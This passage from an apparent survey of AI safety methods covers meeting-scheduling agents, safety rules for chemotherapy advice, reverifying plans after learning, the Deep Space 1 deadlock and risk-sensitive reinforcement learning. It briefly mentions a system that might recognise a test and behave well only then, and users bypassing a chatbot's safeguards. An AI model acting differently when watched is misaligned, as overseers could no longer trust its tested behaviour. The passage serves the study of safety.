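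|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user takes an active part in the small meeting and a passive part in the large one. The huge negative numbers come from the exponential penalty and mean little more than that the agent should never wait indefinitely. The last row shows that asking an absent user about a large meeting is no better than deciding at once.

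For each meeting, an agent used a Markov decision process (MDP) with 2,800 states to choose a strategy as circumstances changed. The states included the time, the user's location and any reply she had given. The reward was the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus penalties for lateness, postponements and contacting her. The penalty was larger for a message to her phone than for a dialog box on her screen. The fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which prevented an agent from postponing a meeting 50 times, as one had done before.

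Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four kinds of failure after the change to MDPs. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

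This is evidence from real use, which the 1994 planner never had, but some of the users had built the system, and Scerri and colleagues report no side-by-side trial of the two versions. They also concede that user feedback is too subjective to show whether the decisions were the best possible. The agents also had side effects on their users. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting, and users felt they had less privacy because the system posted their locations on a web page.

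### Rules that hold whatever the reward

An MDP is only as good as the costs and probabilities its designers put into it. Users often had better information about when they would be able to answer, but few could express it as transition probabilities. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) also argued that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees that the agent's calculated best policy may not provide. Its subtitle presents it as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

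A dont-disturb constraint cannot be applied directly when outcomes are uncertain. If postponing a meeting might push it into the lunch hour, the planner has no single result to check against the constraint.

Pynadath and Tambe instead let users forbid or require particular states and actions. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to noon. Others required the agent to ask them in certain situations, for instance when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would always answer. If $s_0$ is the starting state and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, then forbidding a state $s_f$ means

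$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever reaches } s_f \text{ from } s_0 \mid \pi) = 0.$$

For a required state, the probability must be 1. The rules for actions are similar, but they cover reaching a state and then taking a particular action there.

The algorithm works backwards from the states that a user has forbidden. It marks these states, then rules out any action that a user has forbidden or that could lead to a marked state. If this leaves no permitted action in a state, the algorithm marks that state too, and it repeats the process until nothing changes. It handles requirements similarly, by checking whether every possible result of an action leads to the required state or action. Avoiding what is forbidden takes priority over meeting requirements, and the algorithm uses the reward only to choose among the actions that remain after both steps.

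### A meeting with four states

An invented example shows how the rules spread. Before a meeting, the agent is in the state "Undecided". It can ask the user, postpone the meeting, or let the meeting start without her. If it asks and gets no answer in time, it enters the state "No reply", where it can only postpone the meeting or let it start without her. The other two states end the process. In "Settled", which is worth 10, the meeting takes place at an acceptable time. In "Lunch hour", which is worth 4, it takes place at noon.

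| Action | Possible results | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Settled 0.7, No reply 0.3 | 1 |
| Postpone | Settled 0.9, Lunch hour 0.1 | 0 |
| Start without her | Settled 1.0 | 5 |

Without constraints, the agent postpones at once, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Asking first and postponing only if she doesn't reply is worth −1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.4 = 8.82.

Now the user forbids Lunch hour. Postponing has a one-in-ten chance of leading there, so the algorithm rules it out in both states. The best remaining policy is to ask, and to start without her if she does not reply. Its value is −1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.5, which is 1.9 less than the best policy without the rule. The algorithm would choose the same policy if the chance of a lunchtime meeting were one in a million.

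Suppose the user also forbids the agent to start without her. The "No reply" state then has no permitted action, so the algorithm marks it. Asking can lead to that state, so the algorithm rules out asking too and must then mark "Undecided". No policy is certain to obey both rules. The agent can detect this from the mark on its starting state and tell the user that her rules may conflict.

Dont-disturb constraints cannot conflict in this way, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. In an office, doing nothing may break a rule, because meetings approach and colleagues wait whether or not the agent acts. Pynadath and Tambe's language does not guarantee that the constraints are consistent, but its algorithm can find the conflicts because the MDP has a finite number of states.

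If the user does not change her rules, the algorithm's order of preference leads it to choose the policy more likely to break one. Postponing at once breaks a rule with probability 0.1, while asking first and postponing only if necessary breaks one with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The algorithm records only whether a violation is possible, so it rates the two policies as equally bad and selects postponing at once for its higher reward. Methods that limit the probability of harm, known as constrained MDPs, can distinguish between the two policies.

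Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the computed policy has no chance of breaking a prohibition if and only if its starting state is unmarked. The proof assumes the MDP is correct, but not every number in it has to be accurate. If the real chance of a lunchtime meeting is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the guarantee still holds, because the algorithm had already ruled out postponing. The guarantee fails if the designers assigned zero probability to something that can happen.

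Their proof for requirements is more conservative. The algorithm counts a requirement as unmet if the agent could repeat a loop of states any number of times before doing what is required, even if the agent is certain to leave the loop eventually.

The constraints also reduced computation. Scerri and colleagues combined the rules of all their users, ten in total, and applied them to an MDP of 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28 per cent. In an enlarged version with 4,400 states, they cut it by 53 per cent.

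### Treatments that do harm by design

Chemotherapy poses a different problem, because the treatment itself is harmful. It suppresses the bone marrow, which leaves patients vulnerable to infection and bleeding. The dose that works best against the tumour is often close to one that threatens life. A constraint against lowering a patient's white cell count would forbid the treatment.

In *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (1994), Hammond, Harris and colleagues looked for rules that fit this situation. They were preparing OaSiS, an advisory program for cancer doctors, at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. Doctors treated many patients in clinical trials, each governed by a protocol, a detailed treatment plan of 30 to 50 pages. One clinic might use as many as 40 protocols. OaSiS would recommend the next treatment under the protocol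 and, if the doctor changed the recommendation, check the change for safety.

After analysing many protocols and talking to clinical and pharmacy staff, Hammond and colleagues wrote general rules that they thought might also work outside medicine. They set out four in detail and described a related one about the order of treatments:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Add an action that counteracts the harm of a necessary treatment | Give antibiotics to prevent infection when treatment suppresses the bone marrow |
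| Warn of harm from carrying out a necessary action wrongly | Infuse the drug piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
| Avoid an action that makes a known hazard worse | Avoid the antibiotic gentamicin during and just after treatment with cisplatin |
| Avoid an action that weakens a necessary treatment | Avoid aspirin with interferon, since another painkiller does not weaken it |
| Put actions in the safer order | Give taxol before cisplatin, because the reverse order can cause a severe loss of white blood cells |

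The rule about making a hazard worse shows how they combined the conditions. In slightly simplified notation, with $A$ for the action the doctor is considering, $B$ for the treatment under way and $E$ for an effect, it says:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{necessary}(B) \land \text{produces}(B,E) \land \text{hazardous}(E)\\
&\land\ \text{aggravates}(A,E) \land \text{has-safer-alternative}(A)\\
&\Rightarrow\ \text{avoid } A \text{ during } B
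\end{aligned}$$

Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, and so can gentamicin. Under the rule, if the patient needs cisplatin and a safer antibiotic is available, the doctor should avoid gentamicin. If there is no safer antibiotic, the rule does not apply. A dont-disturb constraint would forbid gentamicin even then, but leaving an infection untreated could kill the patient. But the rule gives no warning when the doctor has no alternative, which may be when she most needs to watch the patient's kidneys.

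Some protocols also guard against too much caution. Under one, a high level of bilirubin in the blood is not a reason to reduce the dose of the drug etoposide. Hammond and colleagues were unsure how to represent such limits on acceptable reasons. In *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*, Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) explained that doctors need not follow every medical guideline rigorously, but in a clinical trial they must keep to the protocol when the validity of the statistics or the safety of patients depends on it.

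The first version of OaSiS used simple if-then logic to check each change to the treatment plan. This logic could not express the order of events or distinguish permitted actions from obligatory ones. The team therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators that mark an action as safe, authorised, preferred or obligatory and specify when it happens. Team member Subrata Das had published work on this modal logic with John Fox in 1993. Their book *Safe and Sound* (2000) covers AI in hazardous applications.

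In 1994 OaSiS was about to have a preliminary evaluation in a cancer clinic, so Hammond and colleagues had no results to show whether the rules prevented harm to patients. The rules were based on written protocols and expert advice.

### What it costs to ask

A doctor using OaSiS is already involved in the decision, so the program does not have to wait for her to answer a message, but using it still takes her attention. Hammond and colleagues worried that automatically generated guidance might seem patronising to a highly trained doctor, and they weighed this against the time saved in writing protocols.

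In Electric Elves the user might not answer the agent at all, and Scerri and colleagues measured how this affected the agent's policy. As they raised the penalty for keeping the user's colleagues waiting, the number of states in which the agent consulted the user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, mistakes about the user's arrival did little harm, so the agent could decide alone. When the penalty was very high, the agent could not risk a slow reply, so it again decided alone, even though its decisions were poor. An agent that follows this calculation may therefore leave its user out of a decision because the stakes are high.

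Asking the user more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a user who receives many at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Scerri and colleagues left this effect for later work because their model dealt with one decision at a time. They also assumed that the user's answers would be correct. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites simulations of disaster response in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and concludes that agents should neither accept nor reject such advice blindly.

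## Checking an agent again after it has learned

Pynadath and Tambe's algorithm gives a guarantee for a policy computed from a fixed model, but the guarantee no longer holds if the agent later learns to behave differently. Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, worked on this problem. She wanted agents to adapt to surprises and respond quickly while staying predictable, but she knew that learning makes them less predictable. Members of the project behind Soar, an architecture for building AI agents, had told her that even its simple learning mechanism could make a system much harder to predict. One of her examples was a program that evolves better ways to fight computer viruses but must not come to behave like a virus itself.

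### A plan that changes in the field

Gordon wrote each agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, which a model checker can search. In each state the agent has a few permitted actions. The action it takes and what it sees the other agents do determine its next state. Gordon's plans can run forever, whereas Weld and Etzioni's end when the agent reaches its goal.

The plan goes through a loop:

1. A designer writes the plan, or an evolutionary algorithm breeds it in a simulator by making random changes to many plans and keeping those that perform best.
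2. A model checker tests whether every sequence of actions that the plan allows has the required properties. If one does not, the plan needs repair.
3. The agent goes into service and changes its plan in small steps as conditions change.
4. After each step, the model checker tests the required properties again. Gordon called this reverification.
5. If the new plan fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan, using the counterexample as a guide.

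Gordon concentrated on the fourth step and left methods of repair to later research.

She studied two classes of property. An invariance property forbids some combination of actions at all times. A response property requires that whenever one action (the trigger) occurs, another (the response) eventually follows.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's worked example is the planetary mission, in which a shuttle rover carries samples and data from a far rover to the lander. The rule that the shuttle rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting keeps the lander from taking in new data while it sends old data. With $\Box$ for "always", this invariance property is

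$$\Box\,\neg(\text{shuttle delivers} \land \text{lander transmits}).$$

Gordon also required that once the far rover has delivered something, the lander eventually receives. The lander's plan is as follows:

| Lander's state | Permitted actions | Next state if the shuttle rover receives | Next state if the shuttle rover delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit or pause | Receiving if the lander transmits, Pausing if it pauses | Transmitting |
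| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

Suppose the far rover is in its collecting state, the shuttle rover in its receiving state and the lander in its transmitting state. The far rover hands its samples to the shuttle rover, and the lander transmits. The shuttle rover then moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state, ready for the delivery. Using her model checker, Gordon confirmed that both properties hold for every sequence the three plans allow. She remarked that most readers would find this difficult or impossible to work out from the diagrams, although the plans are tiny.

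Now suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged and the lander learns to stop using it by deleting "transmit" from its permitted actions. The lander can no longer transmit at all, so it cannot transmit during a delivery. Gordon proved that this kind of deletion also preserves the response property, so the agents can continue without a new check.

A different change has a worse result. Suppose that learning deletes the lander's move from transmitting to receiving and makes the lander stay in the transmitting state instead. The same three actions from the same starting point now put the shuttle rover in its delivering state while the lander is still in its transmitting state. Gordon pointed out that the agents could not reach this combination from that starting point before the change. The shuttle rover's only permitted action there is to deliver, and the lander may transmit, so the invariance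 property fails. The response property also fails, because the lander may transmit forever while the shuttle rover keeps trying to deliver.

Nothing about the second change looks reckless. The lander has gained no new action and simply stays where it is.

### Changes that need no new check

Gordon called a learning step safe for a property if, whenever a plan has the property before the step, it is certain to have it afterwards. Write $\mathcal{L}(S)$ for the set of all action sequences that plan $S$ allows. Deleting a transition, narrowing the condition for it, or removing an action can only make this set smaller. If $S'$ is the plan after the step, then

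$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S).$$

A plan has a property when every action sequence in its set has it. If the plan had the property before the step, the remaining sequences still have it. The argument works for any property of action sequences and for plans of any size, and it takes no computing time while the agent is running.

In Gordon's formalism, a sequence never ends. If learning removed the last permitted action from a state, an agent in that state would be stuck, and the response might never come. The property would still formally hold, because a sequence that stops does not count. Gordon assumed that the learner always leaves a next step, whatever the other agents do. She also noted that the learner must check that it has not produced a useless plan, and she was still developing an efficient way to do this.

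For other changes, the result depends on the property and on whether the agents share a single joint plan or each have their own:

| Change to the plan | Invariance, one joint plan | Invariance, separate plans | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition or remove an action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Shift a condition to another existing transition from the same state | Safe | Needs a check | Needs a check |
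| Stay in the same state instead of moving on | Safe | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check |

If all three agents follow one joint plan, "stay" means that all of them stay, in a combination of states that the model checker has already covered. If they have separate plans, the lander stays while the shuttle rover moves on, which can create a combination that it has not checked. Even in a single plan, staying can break a response property, because the agents may repeat the same step forever and never reach the response.

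### The cost of checking the rest

The other changes need a new check, which is slow with several agents because each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. Three agents with 45 states each, the largest case for which Gordon reported detailed timings, have $45^3 = 91{,}125$ joint states. For response properties, the standard algorithm also starts a second search from each joint state in which a trigger has not yet been followed by its response, to check whether the agents can loop back to that state without responding.

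Gordon reduced the work by using knowledge of what had changed. If one agent changes what it does in one state after one joint action, only the joint states that include that state need updating. With three agents of 45 states each, that is $45^2 = 2{,}025$ of the 91,125 joint states. The new search starts from whichever of these the agents could already reach, and first follows only the changed transition. In the worst case it still has to visit every joint state.

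The agent can use much faster tests when learning only widens the condition for an existing transition in a single plan. Suppose the transition required action a and now also accepts action c. For an invariance property, the agent only needs to check whether c is forbidden. For a response property, it rejects the change if c is a trigger, or if a was the required response and c is not. The time these tests take does not depend on the number of states. Gordon noted that the invariance test resembles Weld and Etzioni's method of checking each action before adding it to a plan.

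She timed the algorithms on a workstation, using three agents with randomly generated plans that had the required property at the start. Each algorithm ran 30 times, on five properties with six sets of plans for each. These are the average times for checking plans of 45 states:

| Change | Property | Standard check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single transition | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.0005 seconds | About 400 times |
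| Any single transition | Response | 0.18 seconds | 0.09 seconds | About 2 times |
| Wider condition | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | About 100,000 times |
| Wider condition | Response | 48 minutes | 0.000006 seconds | About 480 million times |

The last figure is the half-billion-fold speed-up that Gordon announced in her introduction, and it needs two qualifications. The fast test never approves a change that breaks the property, but it rejects many harmless ones. At this size, it rejected roughly 22 of the 30 changes, and about 15 of those were harmless. Gordon replied that an agent with such a fast test can try many changes until one passes, in far less time than the standard method needs for a single check. This works as long as the agent has other useful changes to try. The test also gives no information that would help repair a rejected plan.

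The standard method took 48 minutes because it kept searching until it had found every violation, more than 12,500 per run on average. The gap would probably have been much smaller if it had stopped at the first. In the tests with arbitrary changes to a transition, no change happened to break a property, and the standard check for response properties took less than a fifth of a second. Gordon's more general incremental algorithm, which also looked for every violation, took about 40 minutes on the task that took the standard method 48.

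Gordon reported that she had also programmed the rover example, where she found significant speed-ups, and a board game in which one player evolves its strategy. The published timings all come from random plans, so they are evidence about computing time but not about whether real agents would find enough safe changes to adapt well.

The method could not handle probabilistic plans, or deadlines such as "the lander must receive within an hour", and it dealt with one learning step at a time. The properties described actions but not their physical results, so the model checker could establish that the shuttle rover never performed "deliver" while the lander performed "transmit", but not that the samples arrived intact.

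### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

NASA had meanwhile tried model checking on Remote Agent, an autonomous system that was about to fly. The program could control a spacecraft from general goals instead of a detailed list of commands. It had a planner, a fault-diagnosis component, and an Executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe NASA had launched the previous October to test new technology.

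*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how their group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the Executive in April and May 1997. The group concentrated on how tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft. If one task needs the camera on and another needs it off, the first to lock its setting in a shared table gets it. A background program, the daemon, compares the table with the condition of the spacecraft. If a locked setting no longer holds, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

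The group rewrote about 3,000 lines of code as a simplified 500-line model for SPIN, a widely used model checker. They then checked two properties: every task must release its locks before it ends, and every task that relies on a failed setting must eventually stop. SPIN found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice.

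The first four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interrupt one another at particular moments. In one of them, the daemon checks the table, finds no fault and no new signal, and prepares to sleep until the next signal. If a setting fails just then, the signal arrives before the daemon is asleep and has no effect, so the daemon goes to sleep without detecting the failure. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. In the error that broke the rule about locks, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, leaving the lock in place after the task ended.

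The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors. They had too few chances to test on realistic equipment. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test beds. They ran most variations on simpler simulators.

Remote Agent had controlled the spacecraft in flight for most of a day when, as SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reported, it failed to command the ion engine to shut down as expected. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One of them had checked for new signals, found none, and then missed one that arrived just before it began to wait. SPIN had found the same error in the daemon, another part of the program, two years earlier. The error had not occurred in more than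 300 hours of system tests on the ground.

The spacecraft itself was healthy, and the team ended the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives met. They found the fault that afternoon and completed the rest on the Friday with a new six-hour scenario. They also wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the experiment with Ames, announced the outcome in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

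The 1997 check missed this error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The group at Ames had also been testing the method. It had not been asked to examine the whole Executive and lacked the staff to do so.

After the failure, the same group tried to find the error in a weekend, knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some members read the program and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled the relevant part in Java without being told where the suspected error was, and their model checker reported the deadlock. So the method could expose the error once people had chosen where to look, and that choice was easier because they recognised the pattern from 1997.

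Remote Agent made new plans in flight but did not learn, so people had made the change that put the check out of date. The case supports Gordon's rule that every change needs either a proof that it is harmless or a new check. A faster search would not have solved NASA's problem, because each search in 1997 took at most about 20 seconds, while building the model had taken 12 person-weeks. Gordon's agents needed no separate model because their plans were already automata. Havelund, Lowry and Penix published the NASA work in a software engineering journal in 2001 as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*.

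### What carries over to large neural networks

A large neural network has no list of states and transitions that a model checker could search. A training step usually changes a great many weights at once, and nobody can say in advance which behaviours this adds or removes. Gordon's classes of safe changes therefore have no direct counterpart there.

Some safety proofs still hold after an agent has learned. Suppose an AI agent can act only through a fixed set of commands, and a separate program refuses some of them. If an engineer has proved that no sequence of the permitted commands can delete the back-ups, removing another command can't invalidate the proof. Retraining the network can't either, because the proof covers everything the agent could do with these commands, whatever its weights. But the proof has to allow for the worst possible use of every command, so it's available only for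 narrow sets of commands. If one command runs any program the agent writes, the engineer can prove almost nothing about what the agent could do.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious combination of a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of harm, that others can inspect. Gordon's loop already had a specification and a verifier. The main addition is the world model, which is needed because a property such as "no action injures a person" depends on what happens after the action.

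Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot support high confidence in powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent.

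Bridge engineers agreed on what counted as failure and could measure the loads and the strength of the materials, but for a general AI agent, someone would first have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, and they suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of them learned from data. That reduces the reliance on any single definition, but a learned specification may be wrong, and the verifier cannot detect this. An agent could therefore be proved to meet its specification and still produce undesirable results, which is the problem Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described.

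A similar objection applies to the world model. It has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where effects are uncertain, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. This may be practical for a robot arm in a cage. But if an agent sends messages to people, a model cautious enough to be reliable may include harmful outcomes for almost every message, so the verifier would approve very few.

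Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate a weakness of testing with a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record stops being good evidence of safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. The same change would undermine a proof whose world model assumed the earlier, more cautious drivers. Gordon's agents needed a new check whenever they learned. An agent whose proof relies on a world model would also need one whenever the world stopped matching the model, and somebody would have to detect the mismatch.

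### Agents that change the checker

Gordon's agents can rewrite their plans, but learning never changes the model checker. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a harder case, in which an agent designs a successor that does its own reasoning. Suppose the agent will build the successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will act only when it can prove, in the same formal system, that an action is safe.

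The agent cannot foresee each of the successor's proofs. To argue instead that whatever the successor proves must be true, it has to trust the formal system that both of them use. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove that all of its own proofs lead to true conclusions. The agent therefore cannot approve its successor in this way, even if the successor is safe.

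The obstacle does not arise for the rovers because a fixed program examines their plans directly, and the plans contain no proofs that anyone has to trust. The program can do this because the plans are finite and small enough to search.

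## Reinforcement learning that counts risk as well as reward

Gordon's method did not cover plans whose actions have uncertain results. Pynadath and Tambe's rules did, but they excluded an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm just as they excluded one with a 50% chance. Few machines could work under such a rule, because almost everything a robot or a factory does carries some risk. Researchers in reinforcement learning looked for ways to weigh risk against reward, or to keep risk under a limit.

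The invented chemical plant shows why they thought this necessary. Low heat earns 1 at each step, and high heat earns 2 but risks an explosion. If the chance of an explosion at each step is $p$ and the discount factor is again 0.9, always choosing high heat has the value

$$V = \frac{2}{1 - 0.9\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at one in ten, as before, this average is about 10.5, compared with 10 for low heat. With $p$ at one in a thousand, it is 19.8, so the policy that leads to the disaster has a larger advantage on average when the disaster is rarer.

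An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the plant explodes. If the chance of an explosion is one in ten, any penalty above 1 makes low heat the better choice. If it is one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 991. A penalty of 100 therefore prevents the gamble at one in ten but permits it at one in a thousand, perhaps without the designer realising it. Geibel and Wysotzki, who also used an exploding plant as their example, objected to penalties because the designer doesn't know how probable the disaster remains. They also thought it inappropriate for a measure of the plant's yield to include a penalty for an explosion that might kill people.

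*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the methods for dealing with such problems into two groups. The first changes what the agent optimizes, while the second keeps the usual objective and changes how the agent explores, for example by giving it a teacher. The main risk criteria proposed between 1994 and 2005 belong to the first group.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcome

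Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that decision theory offered many alternatives to expected value and that most researchers in the field had ignored them. Heger chose the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by the worst return they can produce:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of all courses of events $w$ that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return from $w$. In an example of Heger's that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy's average return is 1 higher than another's, but its worst return is 266 lower. The usual criterion selects the first policy, and Heger's selects the second.

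Heger also gave a way to learn such policies from experience. Ordinary Q-learning stores a number for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each new experience moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result, so it ends up near the average. Heger's version, written $\hat{Q}$-learning, keeps the lowest result instead:

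$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Bigr)$$

Suppose both estimates in the plant start at 20. As long as nothing explodes, the estimate for high heat stays at 20, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and the agent prefers high heat. The first explosion cuts that estimate to 2, the reward for that step, because no further rewards follow. No later success can raise it. The estimate for low heat then falls to 10 and stays there, so the agent uses low heat from then on.

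The calculation leaves out the probability of the explosion. High heat would have the same worst return of 2 even if the chance were one in a million, and this makes the agent timid. García and Fernández describe tests that Gaskett published in 2003, in which an agent had to reach a goal in a small world with a cliff, where its moves had uncertain results. With $\hat{Q}$-learning, the agent never reached the goal. Gaskett proposed a compromise between this rule and ordinary Q-learning. At its middle setting, the compromise was just as pessimistic, but the agent reached the goal in some cases.

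When every option can end in disaster, the criterion can also favour the more dangerous one, because it compares the worst possible returns without considering how likely they are. Suppose low heat has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion. Its worst return is then 1 and high heat's is still 2, so the agent chooses high heat, even though it is a hundred million times more likely to cause an explosion.

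Heger suggested a milder criterion that ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen level. If that level is 1 per cent and the chance of an explosion is one in a million at each step, high heat has a value of almost 20. The agent is no longer overly cautious, but it will again run the plant until it explodes.

Robust MDPs apply worst-case reasoning to the model. Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data, so the agent may plan with the wrong ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui, and separately Iyengar, worked out around 2005 how to plan with a set $P$ of possible models:

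$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

The agent averages over chance outcomes, but it assumes the least favourable model in the set. Suppose the plant's engineers know only that the chance of an explosion is between 5 and 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, high heat is worth 8.5, so the agent chooses low heat. If they are sure that the chance is between one and two in a thousand, high heat is worth at least 19.6, and the agent chooses it. A robust MDP therefore protects against mistaken estimates as long as the true value lies in the set, but it doesn't make the agent avoid a small, correctly estimated risk.

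### Giving bad surprises more weight

In an older approach, published in 1972, Howard and Matheson applied an exponential function to the whole return. When risk aversion is mild, this is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, so the agent gives up some reward for a more predictable return. The approach suited planners that had a model of the world, but researchers found it hard to adapt to learning from experience alone.

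Mihatsch and Neuneier avoided this difficulty in the 2002 version of their algorithm by changing the individual learning steps. After each step, the agent compares what it received with what it expected. The difference is called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive error is a pleasant surprise and a negative one a disappointment. In the form given by Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns from a transformed error:

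$$u(\delta) = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. At 0, the agent learns as usual. At 0.5, an outcome that is worse than expected counts three times as much as one that is better than expected by the same amount. At negative values, the agent seeks risk.

Learning settles where the transformed surprises balance out. For high heat in the plant, with a one-in-ten chance of an explosion, this means

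$$0.9\,(1-\kappa)(2 - 0.1V) + 0.1\,(1+\kappa)(2 - V) = 0.$$

With $\kappa = 0$ the solution is the familiar 10.5, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ it is about 6.2. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the solution approaches 2, which is Heger's worst case. Once the agent has learned the value of low heat, its prediction errors there are zero, so that value stays at 10 for every $\kappa$. The agent switches to low heat when $\kappa$ passes about 0.06.

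A single parameter, $\kappa$, thus covers the range from the average to the worst case, but it is hard to set. If the chance of an explosion is one in a thousand, the agent switches only when $\kappa$ passes 0.98. Nobody can tell from $\kappa$ alone how much risk the agent will take, and Geibel and Wysotzki noted that there is no explicit formula for the effect of $\kappa$ on the values.

Researchers have also used the method outside safety. Shen and colleagues generalized it and found that a risk-sensitive learner matched people's choices in an investment task significantly better than a risk-neutral one. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) uses the method to train a trading agent. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version, with separate learning rates for good and bad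 surprises, to model how people learn which of three options gives a reward.

### A limit on expected cost

Both of these methods work on a single number, so any harm has to show up in the reward. A constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps harm separate. It adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d$$

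In the plant, the cost is 1 when an explosion occurs and 0 otherwise. If high heat has a one-in-ten chance of causing an explosion at each step, always choosing it has an expected discounted cost of about 0.53. If the limit $d$ is 0.1, the agent is not allowed to do this.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. With $J_R$ for the expected return and $J_C$ for the expected cost, the Lagrangian is

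$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, is the penalty for each unit of cost. Once the designer has chosen a limit on the cost, a learning algorithm can find the penalty itself. It alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty, raising it if the cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

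In the plant, high heat is better when the price is below 1, and low heat is better when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. The best policy under the limit chooses high heat at random in about 11 per cent of steps, which gives an expected return of 10.1 and an expected cost of exactly 0.1.

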